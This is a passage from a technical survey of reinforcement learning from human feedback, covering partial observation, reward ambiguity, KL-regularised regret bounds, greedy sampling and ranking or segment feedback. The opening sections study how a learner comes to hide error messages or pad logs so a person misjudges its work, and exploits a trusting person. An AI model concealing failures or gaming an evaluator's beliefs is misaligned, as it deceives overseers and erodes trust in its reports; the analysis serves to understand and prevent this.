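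The person's suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, and the person is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. Stopping has a true value of 1 but an apparent value of −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown has a true and apparent value of −2.5. The learner therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure, and loses 3.5 per episode compared with stopping.

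### A log nobody wanted

The second example shows overjustification. The assistant has installed Python, a programming language, and can either stop or install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Compared with stopping, a successful installation adds 5 to the reward and a failure subtracts 1. By default, the log shows failures but not successes. The assistant can choose a detailed log that also shows successes, but the person finds it annoying, so a success with a detailed log adds only 4.

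If the installation succeeds half the time, the default log has a value of 2, the detailed log 1.5 and stopping 0. With the default log, a successful installation looks the same as stopping. Suppose a person who sees such a log thinks there is only a 10% chance that the installation succeeded. A successful installation then has an apparent reward of 0.1 · 5 = 0.5. The default log's apparent value is ½ · 0.5 − ½ · 1 = −0.25 and the detailed log's is 1.5, so the learner chooses the detailed log and loses 0.5 per episode. Lang and colleagues compare the learner to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next.

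The loss is larger when the person is trusting. If they think success is 90% likely, stopping appears to be worth 4.5, so the assistant doesn't even try to install NumPy and loses 2 per episode. The assistant exploits the person's trust without hiding anything, because there is no error message to suppress.

### What remains unknown with unlimited answers

A learner that knows the person's beliefs can do better by looking for rewards that, given those beliefs, explain the person's answers. Lang and colleagues tested this in the two examples with a simulated person. The table shows the loss per episode, calculated from the true values of the learned policies.

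| Task and chance of success | Person's belief about an ambiguous log | Loss of the standard learner | Loss of the learner that knows the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | 3.5 | 0 |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | 2 | 0 |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | 0.5 | 0 |

The simulation used exact answer probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories, so the learner had the equivalent of unlimited data. The learner still failed in the first row because different reward functions lead to the same answers.

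In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The person's answers therefore depend only on the average reward of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely they think each is. If they think both are equally likely, a reward of 10 for each leads to the same answers as 20 for success with errors suppressed and 0 for success without suppression. Under the second pair of rewards, the assistant should always suppress errors. Lang and colleagues attribute the correct policy in the second row to luck, since the rewards are ambiguous there too.

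In the NumPy example, the answers determine everything that matters. The only ambiguous log could mean either stopping or success, but the learner can work out the value of stopping after installing Python from three trajectories with clear logs. It takes the total reward for a failed attempt at NumPy after installing Python, subtracts the total for a failed attempt without Python, and adds the total for doing nothing. The failure reward cancels out, leaving the reward for installing Python and stopping.

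The learner then knows that the ambiguous log seems worth 0.5 more than stopping and that the person gives success a probability of 10%, so success must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 more than stopping.

Lang and colleagues' general theorem describes exactly what remains unknown. Changing the rewards of individual states can change the total rewards of trajectories. If the change in total rewards averages to zero under the person's belief for every observation, it can't be detected from the answers. The set of all these undetectable changes is the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the answers determine the total rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

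Asking for exact scores instead of comparisons wouldn't remove the ambiguity, since people can score only what they believe happened. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one can change which policy is best.

### When the learner gets the beliefs slightly wrong

Nobody knows a person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity contains only zero, a small error ρ in the assumed beliefs changes the inferred total rewards by at most ρ times a constant. This also limits the loss per episode of the learner's final policy. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't bound the regret during learning.

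The constant can be large. In the last row of the table, the learner divides 0.5 by the probability the person assigns to success. If it assumes 20% instead of 10%, it infers that success is worth only 2.5 and goes back to the detailed log. Any assumed probability above 12.5% leads to this mistake, so an error of just over 2.5 percentage points is enough. With the trusting person, the learner would divide 4.5 by a number near 0.9, and a small error would hardly matter. An outcome that people consider unlikely has little influence on their answers, so the learner has to magnify a small difference to infer its reward.

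Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that people don't assign probabilities to entire trajectories of a complex system. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, the aspects of a trajectory that a person cares about. A trajectory's total reward is the sum of each feature's strength times its reward. The person judges the trajectory by applying the same rewards to the strengths they believe they have seen. Even someone who sees everything may get the strengths wrong, for example if they read a whole proof but can't tell whether it is correct. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise suggests modelling flaws in human judgement as partial observation.

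Suppose the resident cares about two features, a delivered cup and a broken plate, with rewards of 1 and −3. In one episode, the robot delivers the cup but breaks a plate in a room without a camera. The resident believes the plate is intact and gives a score of 1. In another episode, the resident sees a delivered cup and a broken plate and gives a score of −2. Given the resident's beliefs in both episodes, a learner can infer that a broken plate has a reward of −3 and apply this to the broken plate the resident never saw. If the resident had never believed that a plate was broken, the learner could not infer this reward from any number of scores.

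Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the answers leave no ambiguity about total rewards. This holds in particular if adding and scaling the beliefs people form across all observations can produce every feature combination that can occur. People therefore don't have to see every trajectory, as long as what they believe in some situations covers what actually happens in others.

The learner doesn't need the person's exact list of features. A different list works if it can represent every reward function and every pattern of answers that the true list allows, and if the resulting model is complete. A longer list makes it easier to represent these but harder to make the model complete, because the beliefs have to cover more combinations. Lang and Forré propose taking features from the internal representations of large AI models, but they present this as a preliminary idea and don't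 test it.

### A constant loss per episode

Anyone stating a regret bound for partial observation has to say whether it measures regret in true value or in apparent value. One could treat the person's belief as an internal state in the model of Kausik and colleagues, with apparent reward as the reward. If the visible history determines what the person sees and believes, their theorem applies, and regret in apparent value is sublinear for a simple enough class of rewards. In the first CUDA example, the assistant that hides its errors has zero regret by this measure, but its true regret grows by 0.5 per episode.

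The equation for apparent value connects the two measures. Adding it up over all episodes gives

true regret ≤ apparent regret + K · (average underestimate of the best policy) + the sum of the average overestimates of the policies played.

The existing proofs bound only the apparent regret. In the CUDA example, the other two terms add up to 1.5 per episode once the assistant always hides its errors. This is three times the actual loss, but it correctly indicates that the regret may be linear.

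Knowing the person's beliefs doesn't always remove the linear term. Suppose the resident can see the hallway but not the back of the house. They can't tell whether an unseen trip went through the garden or the cellar, and they consider both equally likely. The hallway is worth 0.8. In one case the garden is worth 1 and the cellar 0, and in the other the values are reversed. The resident gives an unseen trip an apparent reward of 0.5 in both cases, so the learner gets the same answers and behaves the same way.

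Averaged over the two cases, the hallway earns 0.8 and each of the other routes earns 0.5, while the best policy earns 1 in either case. However many questions it asks, any learner therefore loses at least 0.2 per episode on average over the two cases. Its regret over K episodes is at least 0.2K in one of them, which is 2,000 after 10,000 episodes.

Let c be the smallest loss per episode that a learner can guarantee across all reward functions that still fit the human's answers, however many the human gives. Over K episodes, any regret bound that covers all these functions must grow at least as fast as cK. The average loss can therefore approach zero in every case only if a single reward function remains or one policy is best under all those that do. Otherwise, the best possible bound is cK plus a sublinear term for the loss incurred while learning.

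To achieve that bound, the learner has to choose carefully among the remaining reward functions. Suppose the garden and the cellar are both worth 0.5. A standard learner treats the apparent rewards as the true ones and correctly chooses the hallway. A learner that models the resident's beliefs can infer only that the two values average 0.5. If it arbitrarily assigns 1 to the garden and 0 to the cellar, it chooses the garden and loses 0.3 per episode. Lang and colleagues give a similar example and leave open how a learner should choose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, always choosing the hallway limits the loss to 0.2. Kazemipour and colleagues' learner similarly optimizes for the worst case when some rewards are unobservable.

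Better observation can remove the constant loss. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements based on partial observations with a few high-effort ones based on full observations, or letting people question the learner about what they didn't see. If the resident watched complete trips through the garden and the cellar, they would prefer the better trip in 73% of comparisons, and about 20 comparisons would identify it with roughly 99% confidence. Questioning the learner would take less effort, but the resident would need a way to check that its answers are true.

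## Staying close to a reference model, and the size of rewards (from 2023)

The assistant that learned to hide its errors was maximising a reward it had inferred wrongly. Language models run the same risk because they are usually trained on the scores of a reward model, which has learned from a limited number of comparisons. Its scores for unusual answers are little more than guesses, and training for high scores will lead the language model to answers whose scores are too high. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) that replaced the human with a fixed reward model, whose scores counted as the true reward. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, its true reward rose at first, then stalled or fell beyond a certain distance.

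Engineers subtract from the reward a penalty for distance from a reference model, usually the language model before it was trained on human feedback. The penalty limits how far the model can follow a wrong estimate of the reward, but it doesn't correct the estimate. It also changes which policy is best, and therefore what regret means.

### The best policy under the penalty

Most of this theory treats a complete response to a prompt as a single action, so each of the K rounds is a one-step episode. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the responses a that policy π gives. Here π_ref is the reference model. The regularised value of a policy is

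J(π) = V(π) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_ref),

so a larger η means a weaker penalty. For a single prompt, the policy with the highest regularised value is

π_η(a) = π_ref(a) · e^(ηr(a)) / Z,

where r(a) is the reward of response a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(a) and insert the result into J. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

J(π) = (1/η) · log Z − (1/η) · KL(π, π_η).

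The divergence is zero if π equals π_η and positive otherwise, so π_η is the unique optimum. KL-regularised regret adds up how far the learner's policies fall short of it:

KL-regularised regret(K) = the sum over k = 1, …, K of J(π_η) − J(πₖ).

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. With η = 1, the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective gives the better response e/(e + 1) ≈ 73% of the time. A learner that plays this policy has no KL-regularised regret, but it loses 0.27 reward per round compared with always giving the better response, or about 2,700 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that always gives the better response has no ordinary regret, but its KL-regularised regret grows by 0.31 per round, because its regularised value is 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31 and the maximum is 0.62.

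The ordinary loss depends on η and on how often the reference model already gives the better response.

| η | Better response is half of the reference model's answers | Better response is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | optimum gives it 73% of the time, loses 0.27 | gives it 0.3% of the time, loses 0.997 |
| 5 | 99.3%, loses 0.007 | 13%, loses 0.87 |
| 10 | 99.995%, loses 0.00005 | 96%, loses 0.04 |

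### Why the regret can grow logarithmically

With the penalty, small errors in the estimated rewards barely lower the regularised value, because it is nearly flat around its optimum. In the example with η = 1, suppose the learner estimates the difference between the two rewards as 1.1 instead of 1. It then gives the better response 75% of the time instead of 73%, and its regularised value falls by only 0.001. If the estimate is 1.2, the value falls by 0.0037, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

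Without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward. A small error in the estimated rewards then either changes nothing or makes the learner switch to another response, whose true reward can be lower by as much as the error.

With the penalty, the loss in round k is at most about η times the average squared error of the reward estimate. This squared error falls roughly as 1/k, as in Lee and colleagues' argument for circular preferences, so the losses over K rounds add up to about log K.

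*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) first used this effect to get a faster rate for one-step problems. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the best regularised value grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². If all other factors are 1, ε = 0.01 requires 100 samples instead of 10,000. For small ε, no algorithm can use fewer than order η · log N/ε samples, where N is roughly the number of candidate reward functions.

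Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the corresponding regret bound for a learner that receives numerical rewards and explores optimistically. Its KL-regularised regret is of order

η · d_E · log(NK),

where d_E is the eluder dimension. They extended the result to episodes of H steps, where the bound gains a factor of H².

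This is consistent with the lower bound of order √K for ordinary regret. In each round, the ordinary loss is at most the KL-regularised loss plus log(1/p)/η, where p is the probability that the reference model gives the best response. For a fixed η, the sum of the second term grows linearly with K. Letting η grow in proportion to √K reduces that sum to order √K, but it also raises the bound of Zhao and colleagues to order √K, because that bound is proportional to η.

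### Large rewards and one-sided comparisons

A fast rate in K is of little use if the constant in front of it is very large. In the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature factor grows exponentially with R_max, the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. Until 2025, every known bound for online learning from comparisons in this model contained such an exponential factor, and Xie and colleagues (2024) conjectured that it might be unavoidable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) disproved the conjecture in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* with an algorithm called SE-POPO.

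They trace the problem to the response that the learner compares its own against. Suppose the learner wants to know whether a response has reward 5 or 10. Against a poor response with reward 0, it would win 99.3% of comparisons if its reward is 5 and 99.995% if its reward is 10, which are hard to tell apart. Against a response with reward 5, the rates would be 50% and 99.3%, which are easy to tell apart. Many earlier algorithms drew the second response from the reference model, which causes the same problem as the fixed reference trajectory in the Preference-to-Reward Interface.

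SE-POPO replaces the opponent step by step:

1. It starts with the reference model as the opponent.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, it compares responses from its current policy with responses from the opponent. It explores optimistically, but it is optimistic about how often a policy would beat the opponent, not about the policy's reward.
3. It makes the resulting policy the new opponent and starts again.

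At the end of each interval, the new policy beats the opponent almost as often as the best policy would, which is nearly always if the opponent has a much lower reward than the best policy. Even a policy that wins only 75% of comparisons with a given response must have a reward about 1.1 higher, so each interval raises the opponent's reward by at least a constant. About R_max intervals are therefore enough to bring the opponent close to the best policy.

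Once the opponent is good, win rates reveal rewards. Let y⋆ be the best response, y the learner's response and y′ the opponent's. Chen and colleagues prove that if y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The factor in front is now proportional to R_max instead of exponential in it.

The theorem concerns one-step choices and bounds the number of samples needed to come within ε of the truly best policy, without the penalty. The algorithm still uses a penalty, but one so weak that its effect disappears as the number of rounds grows. The number of samples is of order

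d · R_max⁷ · log N/ε².

The new factor, R_max^7, is smaller than e^(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21, so the bound isn't an improvement for moderate rewards. At R_max = 10, for example, the new factor is 10 million, while e^10 is about 22,000. Some older bounds, such as that of Pacchiano and colleagues, lead to a factor of e^(2R_max), and the new factor is smaller than that once R_max exceeds about 7. The main theorem also assumes that the answer probabilities are linear in d known features. If the rewards are linear in a few features, the probabilities generally aren't linear in the same features, because the logistic function is nonlinear, so d may be much larger than the number of reward parameters. Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general classes using another measure of complexity.

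They also tested a simplified version on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model to supply the preferences. After three rounds of training, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40%, compared with 38% for a method that uses reward-based optimistic exploration and 36% for repeated DPO. Its responses were slightly longer than those of repeated DPO.

A separate test supports the explanation more directly. Between the second and third rounds of training, the average reward rose by 3.3 points when both responses came from the current model, but by only 1.5 when one came from the original model. (These figures assume that the paper's table swaps the two third-round averages, which otherwise contradict the text.) The win rates against the original model differed by less than two percentage points, as one would expect if it had become too weak an opponent to show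 which model is better.

### Exploring without a bonus

Optimistic exploration requires computing how uncertain the learner is about each response, which is hard for a large model. In practice, engineers often skip this step and train on a fitted reward model's estimates, which theorists call greedy sampling. Greedy sampling can fail badly in an ordinary bandit problem. If the robot's first trip through the hallway goes wrong, the robot may never go there again, and its regret grows linearly.

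Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that this can't happen under the KL penalty. In each round, their learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference model. The person picks the better one, and the learner refits its model of the person's preferences by maximum likelihood. It then adopts the policy that would be optimal if this estimate were exact.

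If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy of the form π_η gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times as often as the reference model does. With η = 1, a response that makes up 10% of the reference model's answers makes up between 3.7% and 27% of the learner's. A few unlucky pieces of feedback therefore can't stop the learner from trying a response again. The learner's KL-regularised regret is logarithmic for the Bradley–Terry model and also for general preferences, where it measures how the policy does against its strongest opponent in the penalised game. Both bounds are for one-step choices and still depend on the eluder dimension.

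*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, September 2026) removed the eluder dimension. The proof doesn't need to count surprises because, under the penalty, any two policies of the form π_η differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) in how often they give a response. The average squared error under the next policy is therefore at most e^(2η) times the average under each earlier policy. The estimate's total squared error on the data from those earlier policies is of order log(NK), so after k rounds the error under the next policy is of order e^(2η) · log(NK)/k. Summing over k adds the factor log K.

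The table shows the bounds on KL-regularised regret for one-step choices, omitting constants.

| Source | Feedback | Exploration | Regret over K rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | numerical rewards | optimistic | η · d_E · log(NK) |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Bradley–Terry comparisons | greedy | ηe^(2η) · d_E · log(NK) |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | general preferences | greedy | (ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η)) · d_E · log(NK) |
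| *When Greedy Sampling Explores* | numerical rewards or Bradley–Terry comparisons | greedy | ηe^(2η) · log K · log(NK) |
| *When Greedy Sampling Explores* | general preferences | greedy | ηe^(3η) · log K · log(NK) |

The 2025 paper's main theorem for general preferences shows only a factor of e^η. Wang and colleagues traced the larger factors in the table through that paper's appendix. Lee and colleagues' bound avoids the e^(9η) factor.

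The new bound works best when the penalty is strong. It is smaller than the optimistic bound for numerical rewards when e^(2η) · log K is less than d_E. The next table applies this condition to a million rounds and also lists the ordinary loss from the example with two equally likely responses.

| η | e^(2η) | Greedy bound is smaller if d_E exceeds | Ordinary loss of the optimum per round |
|---|---|---|---|
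| 0.5 | 2.7 | 38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 400 | 5,600 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 300,000 | 0.007 |

Greedy sampling's guarantee is therefore strongest when the penalty keeps the learner furthest from the best response. The inequality between the two kinds of regret leads to the same conclusion. Reducing the ordinary loss requires a larger η, but when η reaches about ½ · log K, the factor e^(2η) is as large as K. The greedy bound therefore guarantees only that the average ordinary loss falls about as fast as 1/log K.

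Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism in a simulation with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower KL-regularised regret than optimism for small and moderate η, but higher regret for large η.

With comparisons, these bounds, like that of Lee and colleagues, count only the policy that gives the first response. The second response always comes from the reference model, which in the example with η = 1 has a KL-regularised loss of 0.12 in every round. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing the second response this way. It does little harm here because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no response has more than a 73% chance of beating another. The greedy theorems therefore don't solve the problem of large rewards.

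### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

Logarithmic regret still grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (April 2026), Kang proved that greedy sampling can keep a different measure, temperature-zero regret, below a fixed limit however many rounds it runs. In each round, this measure takes the response that the learned reward model ranks highest and counts how much worse it is than the truly best one. The regret is the total over all rounds. It differs from both KL-regularised regret and the ordinary regret of the responses the learner gives.

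In the example with two responses, this regret stops growing once the reward model reliably ranks the better response first. The learner may still estimate the difference as 1.1 instead of 1, which adds to its KL-regularised regret. With η = 1, it also still gives people the worse response about 27% of the time while collecting feedback. The result is useful to a company that trains a reward model and later uses it to pick the best of several responses, but it does not cover the quality of the responses that people see during training.

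The theorem covers one-step choices and has three conditions:

- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The set of candidates is compact, which holds for any finite list and for many sets with bounded parameters.
- Under every candidate, the best response to almost every prompt is better than all others by at least some fixed margin.

Because of the margin, any reward function that picks a wrong response must predict noticeably different answers from those the true reward function predicts. The chance that such a function still fits the data best after k rounds therefore falls exponentially with k. If this chance were 0.99^k, for example, the expected number of rounds with a wrong choice would be at most 99, even over infinitely many rounds. By the same argument, if the comparisons are collected in advance from the reference model, the number needed to reduce the shortfall to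 ε grows only as log(1/ε).

The margin condition is strict because it applies to every candidate reward function, not only the true one. Suppose one candidate gives the hallway a higher reward, another gives the garden a higher reward, and the first can be changed gradually into the second without leaving the set. Some function along the way must reward both routes equally, which violates the condition. The candidates must therefore either fall into separate groups with gaps between them or all agree on the best response, which leaves nothing to learn. Kang defends the margin by arguing that users may not reliably notice very small differences. But the limit can be very large when the margin is small, because telling apart two responses whose rewards differ by 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons.

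### When no candidate reward function is right

All the logarithmic and bounded results so far assume that the true reward function is among the candidates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption for learners that receive noisy numerical rewards. This problem differs from labels that deviate from the assumed model, because here the feedback is right on average but the learner can't represent the true reward function.

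Let ζ be the largest error that the best candidate makes on any prompt and response. For one-step choices, Hong and colleagues bound the KL-regularised regret by order

η · [d_E · log(NK) + Kζ²].

The second term is linear in K, so a learner with the wrong class of reward functions may keep losing the same amount in every round. With the penalty, this loss is small because it depends on the square of the error. Suppose the candidate reward functions consider only a response's length and politeness. Two responses are equally long and polite, but only one is correct, and people give it a reward 0.2 higher. The best candidate gives both responses the average of the two rewards, so the error ζ is 0.1. If the reference model gives the two responses equally often, so does the learner. With η = 1, this adds 0.005 per round to the learner's KL-regularised regret, which is within the 0.01 that the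 bound allows. Its ordinary regret grows by 0.1 per round, 20 times as fast.

For episodes of H steps, the bound is of order

ηH²d_E + ηH³Kζ²,

omitting logarithms. Here d_E adds up the eluder dimensions of all the steps, and ζ measures the error in predicting a step's reward plus the regularised value of what follows. The dependence on H³ is severe. With η = 1, H = 10 and ζ = 0.1, the second term is 10 per episode, as much as an entire episode can earn. With ζ = 0.01, it is 0.1.

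The learner must know ζ in advance because it adds ζ to its optimistic margins. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several guesses and letting another algorithm choose among them, which adds regret. They also point out that ζ is a worst-case measure and that the KL penalty may fail to protect a model if the reward errors are occasionally enormous.

### Other ways to measure distance

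The KL divergence is a relatively mild penalty on responses that the reference model rarely gives, and some engineers use stronger ones. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a family of penalties, each the average of f(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the reference model's responses for some convex function f. With f(x) = x · log x, the penalty is the KL divergence. Adding (x − 1)² to f gives a mixture of the KL and chi-squared divergences. If the learner gives a response ten times as often as the reference model does, f is 23 under KL and 104 under the mixture.

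For one-step choices and Bradley–Terry comparisons, an optimistic algorithm has regret of order

η · C · d_E · log(NK)

against the best policy under the chosen penalty. The constant C depends on f. It is 1 for KL and less than 1 for the mixture. For the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two policies, it is at least 1. The theorem doesn't cover penalties such as total variation, under which the best policy may give some responses with probability zero.

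Each penalty defines its own best policy, so a smaller C doesn't mean that people get better responses. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the mixture led to smaller shortfalls than KL, but each shortfall was measured against a different best policy.

The second algorithm avoids computing uncertainty by mostly sampling the responses whose probability would change most if the estimated reward were slightly wrong. Under KL, a response's probability and its sensitivity to the reward are both proportional to e^(ηr), so sampling by sensitivity is the same as sampling from the learned policy. This also helps explain why greedy sampling works well with KL. The theorem for the second algorithm bounds the shortfall of the final policy rather than the regret during learning. This shortfall shrinks as 1/K once K is large.

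### How far a number of comparisons can take a model

These bounds all hold for a penalty strength chosen in advance. Aouad and colleagues ask how far a learner should move from the reference model when it has only n comparisons. They study the offline, one-step setting and bound the learner's gain in true reward over the reference model rather than its regret.

In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The learner may choose any policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most D. Its gain is then at most

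s · √(2 · min(D, log(1 + 2pn))),

and a suitable choice of comparisons achieves this up to a constant factor.

The formula follows from the fact that the best of m normal draws is roughly √(2 · log m) standard deviations above the mean. A budget of D lets the learner pick the best of about e^D responses, and n comparisons can involve at most 2n responses, of which only a share p suits the prompt. The budget should therefore grow in proportion to log(pn). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one lets the learner exploit errors in its reward estimate.

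To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true reward it reached. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve proportional to √(log n) plus a constant, where n is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation. A curve based on log n fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.0%, while √n explained only 80% and n only 57%. For the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, √(log n) fitted significantly better than log n. Increasing n from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log n) by only 1.4.

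The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas the regret bounds assume that every comparison helps to identify one reward function that applies to all responses. If rewards depended on a few known features, a learner could estimate the features' weights from a moderate number of comparisons and then recognise good responses that nobody had compared. Its gain would then no longer be limited by log n.

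## Rankings, labels on parts, edits and written comments (from 2023)

A person who picks the better of two responses gives the learner at most one bit of information. The same person could rank several responses, label parts of an episode, correct a mistake or explain in writing what went wrong. The time they take to answer also depends on how strongly they prefer one option. To use any of these signals, the learner needs a model of how the signal depends on the reward.

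### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single model for all of these signals. A person chooses an option c from a set C, and each option stands for a trajectory ψ(c). The probability of choosing c is

P(c) = e^(β · r(ψ(c))) / [sum over all options c′ in C of e^(β · r(ψ(c′)))],

where r is the trajectory's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. With β = 0 they choose at random, and with a very large β they nearly always choose the best.

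| Signal | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two trajectories shown | the trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have performed | the trajectory itself |
| Correction by pushing the robot | every push they could have given | the robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switching the robot off | pressing the button or doing nothing | stopping at that moment, or carrying on as planned |
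| Instruction in words | every instruction they could have given | a random trajectory that follows the instruction |

For two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. A demonstration can be more informative than a comparison because the person has passed over many more alternatives. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room to reach a goal. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal reveals nothing about the value of reaching it, but a demonstration gives some information about that value because the person could have gone somewhere else.

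The learner has to know what the alternatives were. Suppose the resident shows the robot the way 20 times and always takes the hallway because the playroom door is too heavy for them. The demonstrations don't show which route is better. But a learner that thinks both routes were options, with β = 1, will find a hallway advantage of 0.4 about 300 times as likely as a playroom advantage of 0.2. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about unseen options can lead to worse inferences.

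The learner also needs to know β, which may differ between signals. Suppose the resident compares the hallway with the cluttered playroom at β = 1 but demonstrates routes more carefully, at β = 5. When the floor is clear, they demonstrate the playroom rather than the hallway 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both signals infers that the clear playroom is 1.0 better than the hallway, when it is only 0.2 better. It correctly estimates that the cluttered playroom is 0.4 worse, so it rates the playroom 0.3 better on average, and the robot takes the wrong route. The learner could use a separate β for each signal, but to estimate their ratio it would need both signals about the same routes.

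The formula gives the probability of each answer, but a regret bound needs a separate proof for each signal. Several of the existing proofs cover only one-step choices.

### Rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings of q items. The person picks the best of all q items with probabilities proportional to e^r, then the best of the remaining q − 1, and so on. For the three trips in the robot's house, with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0.4, the correct order has probability

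e^1/(e^1 + e^0.8 + e^0.4) · e^0.8/(e^0.8 + e^0.4) ≈ 0.42 · 0.60 ≈ 0.25,

compared with 0.17 for a random order.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the Plackett–Luce model for rewards that are linear in d features. The learner receives n rankings collected in advance, so the paper bounds how far its final policy falls short of the optimal one, rather than its regret. The learner can fit the model to whole rankings or split each ranking of q items into its q(q − 1)/2 pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

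When rankings are split into pairs, the shortfall is of order √(d/n), times factors for curvature and coverage, however many items each ranking contains. The bound for whole rankings is larger by a factor of q², and Zhu and colleagues attribute this factor to a loose proof. With enough data, though, fitting whole rankings is more accurate. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which fits the model to a vision-language model's rankings of trajectory segments, also notes that splitting a ranking discards its joint structure.

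A large-sample calculation shows what these bounds miss. If seven responses have equal rewards, one full ranking contains as much information as 8.8 independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. Splitting the ranking into 21 pairs recovers the equivalent of 7.9 comparisons. This is far below 21 because the pairs overlap. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Ranking still saves work, since the person reads seven responses instead of about 18 for separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to rank more than seven options.

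Learning from a fixed dataset is still risky when the data are rankings. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which a learner that acts on its best estimate has an average shortfall of at least 0.1, no matter how much data it has. Their learner marks down actions that the data cover poorly, and its shortfall goes to zero as the data grow. They extend their results to comparisons and rankings of whole trajectories when the transitions are known.

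For learners that gather their own data over several steps, Wang and colleagues extend the Preference-to-Reward Interface to rankings. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the outcomes of comparisons between pairs with no item in common are independent, so ranking q/2 copies of one trajectory and q/2 copies of another gives q/2 independent comparisons of the two. This reduces the number of questions by a factor of about q, up to the point where a single ranking provides all the comparisons the interface needs for a trajectory. The theorem bounds the number of episodes and questions but does not bound regret.

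Wang and colleagues warn that this gain may be an artefact of the model. A person who prefers the hallway trip would probably rank all its copies first instead of judging each pair separately.

### Labels on parts of an episode

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study feedback given more often than once per episode but less often than once per step. They divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments, and a person gives feedback on each. In a driving video, a segment might show the car parking or crossing a junction. The feedback is either a good-or-bad label, which is good with probability σ(partial return), or a score equal to the partial return plus noise. The theorems bound ordinary regret in total reward for multi-step problems with known or unknown transitions.

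With good-or-bad labels, more segments can help enormously. If each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max, then even with known transitions and many episodes, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order

e^(H · r_max/(2m)) · √(SAmK),

apart from an arbitrarily small reduction in the exponent. Du and colleagues' algorithm, a form of Thompson sampling, has the same exponential factor but larger powers of S, A and H.

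Up to a constant, the exponential factor is the square root of the curvature factor for one segment. Shorter segments reduce it because their partial returns are smaller, and the logistic curve is steeper there. But they increase the factor √m, because the label for a very short segment is almost a coin flip. The table shows both effects for H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the values in Du and colleagues' experiments.

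| Segments m | Largest partial return | Exponential factor | Exponential factor times √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 billion | 72 billion |
| 5 | 10 | 150 | 330 |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 39 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 16 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 13 |

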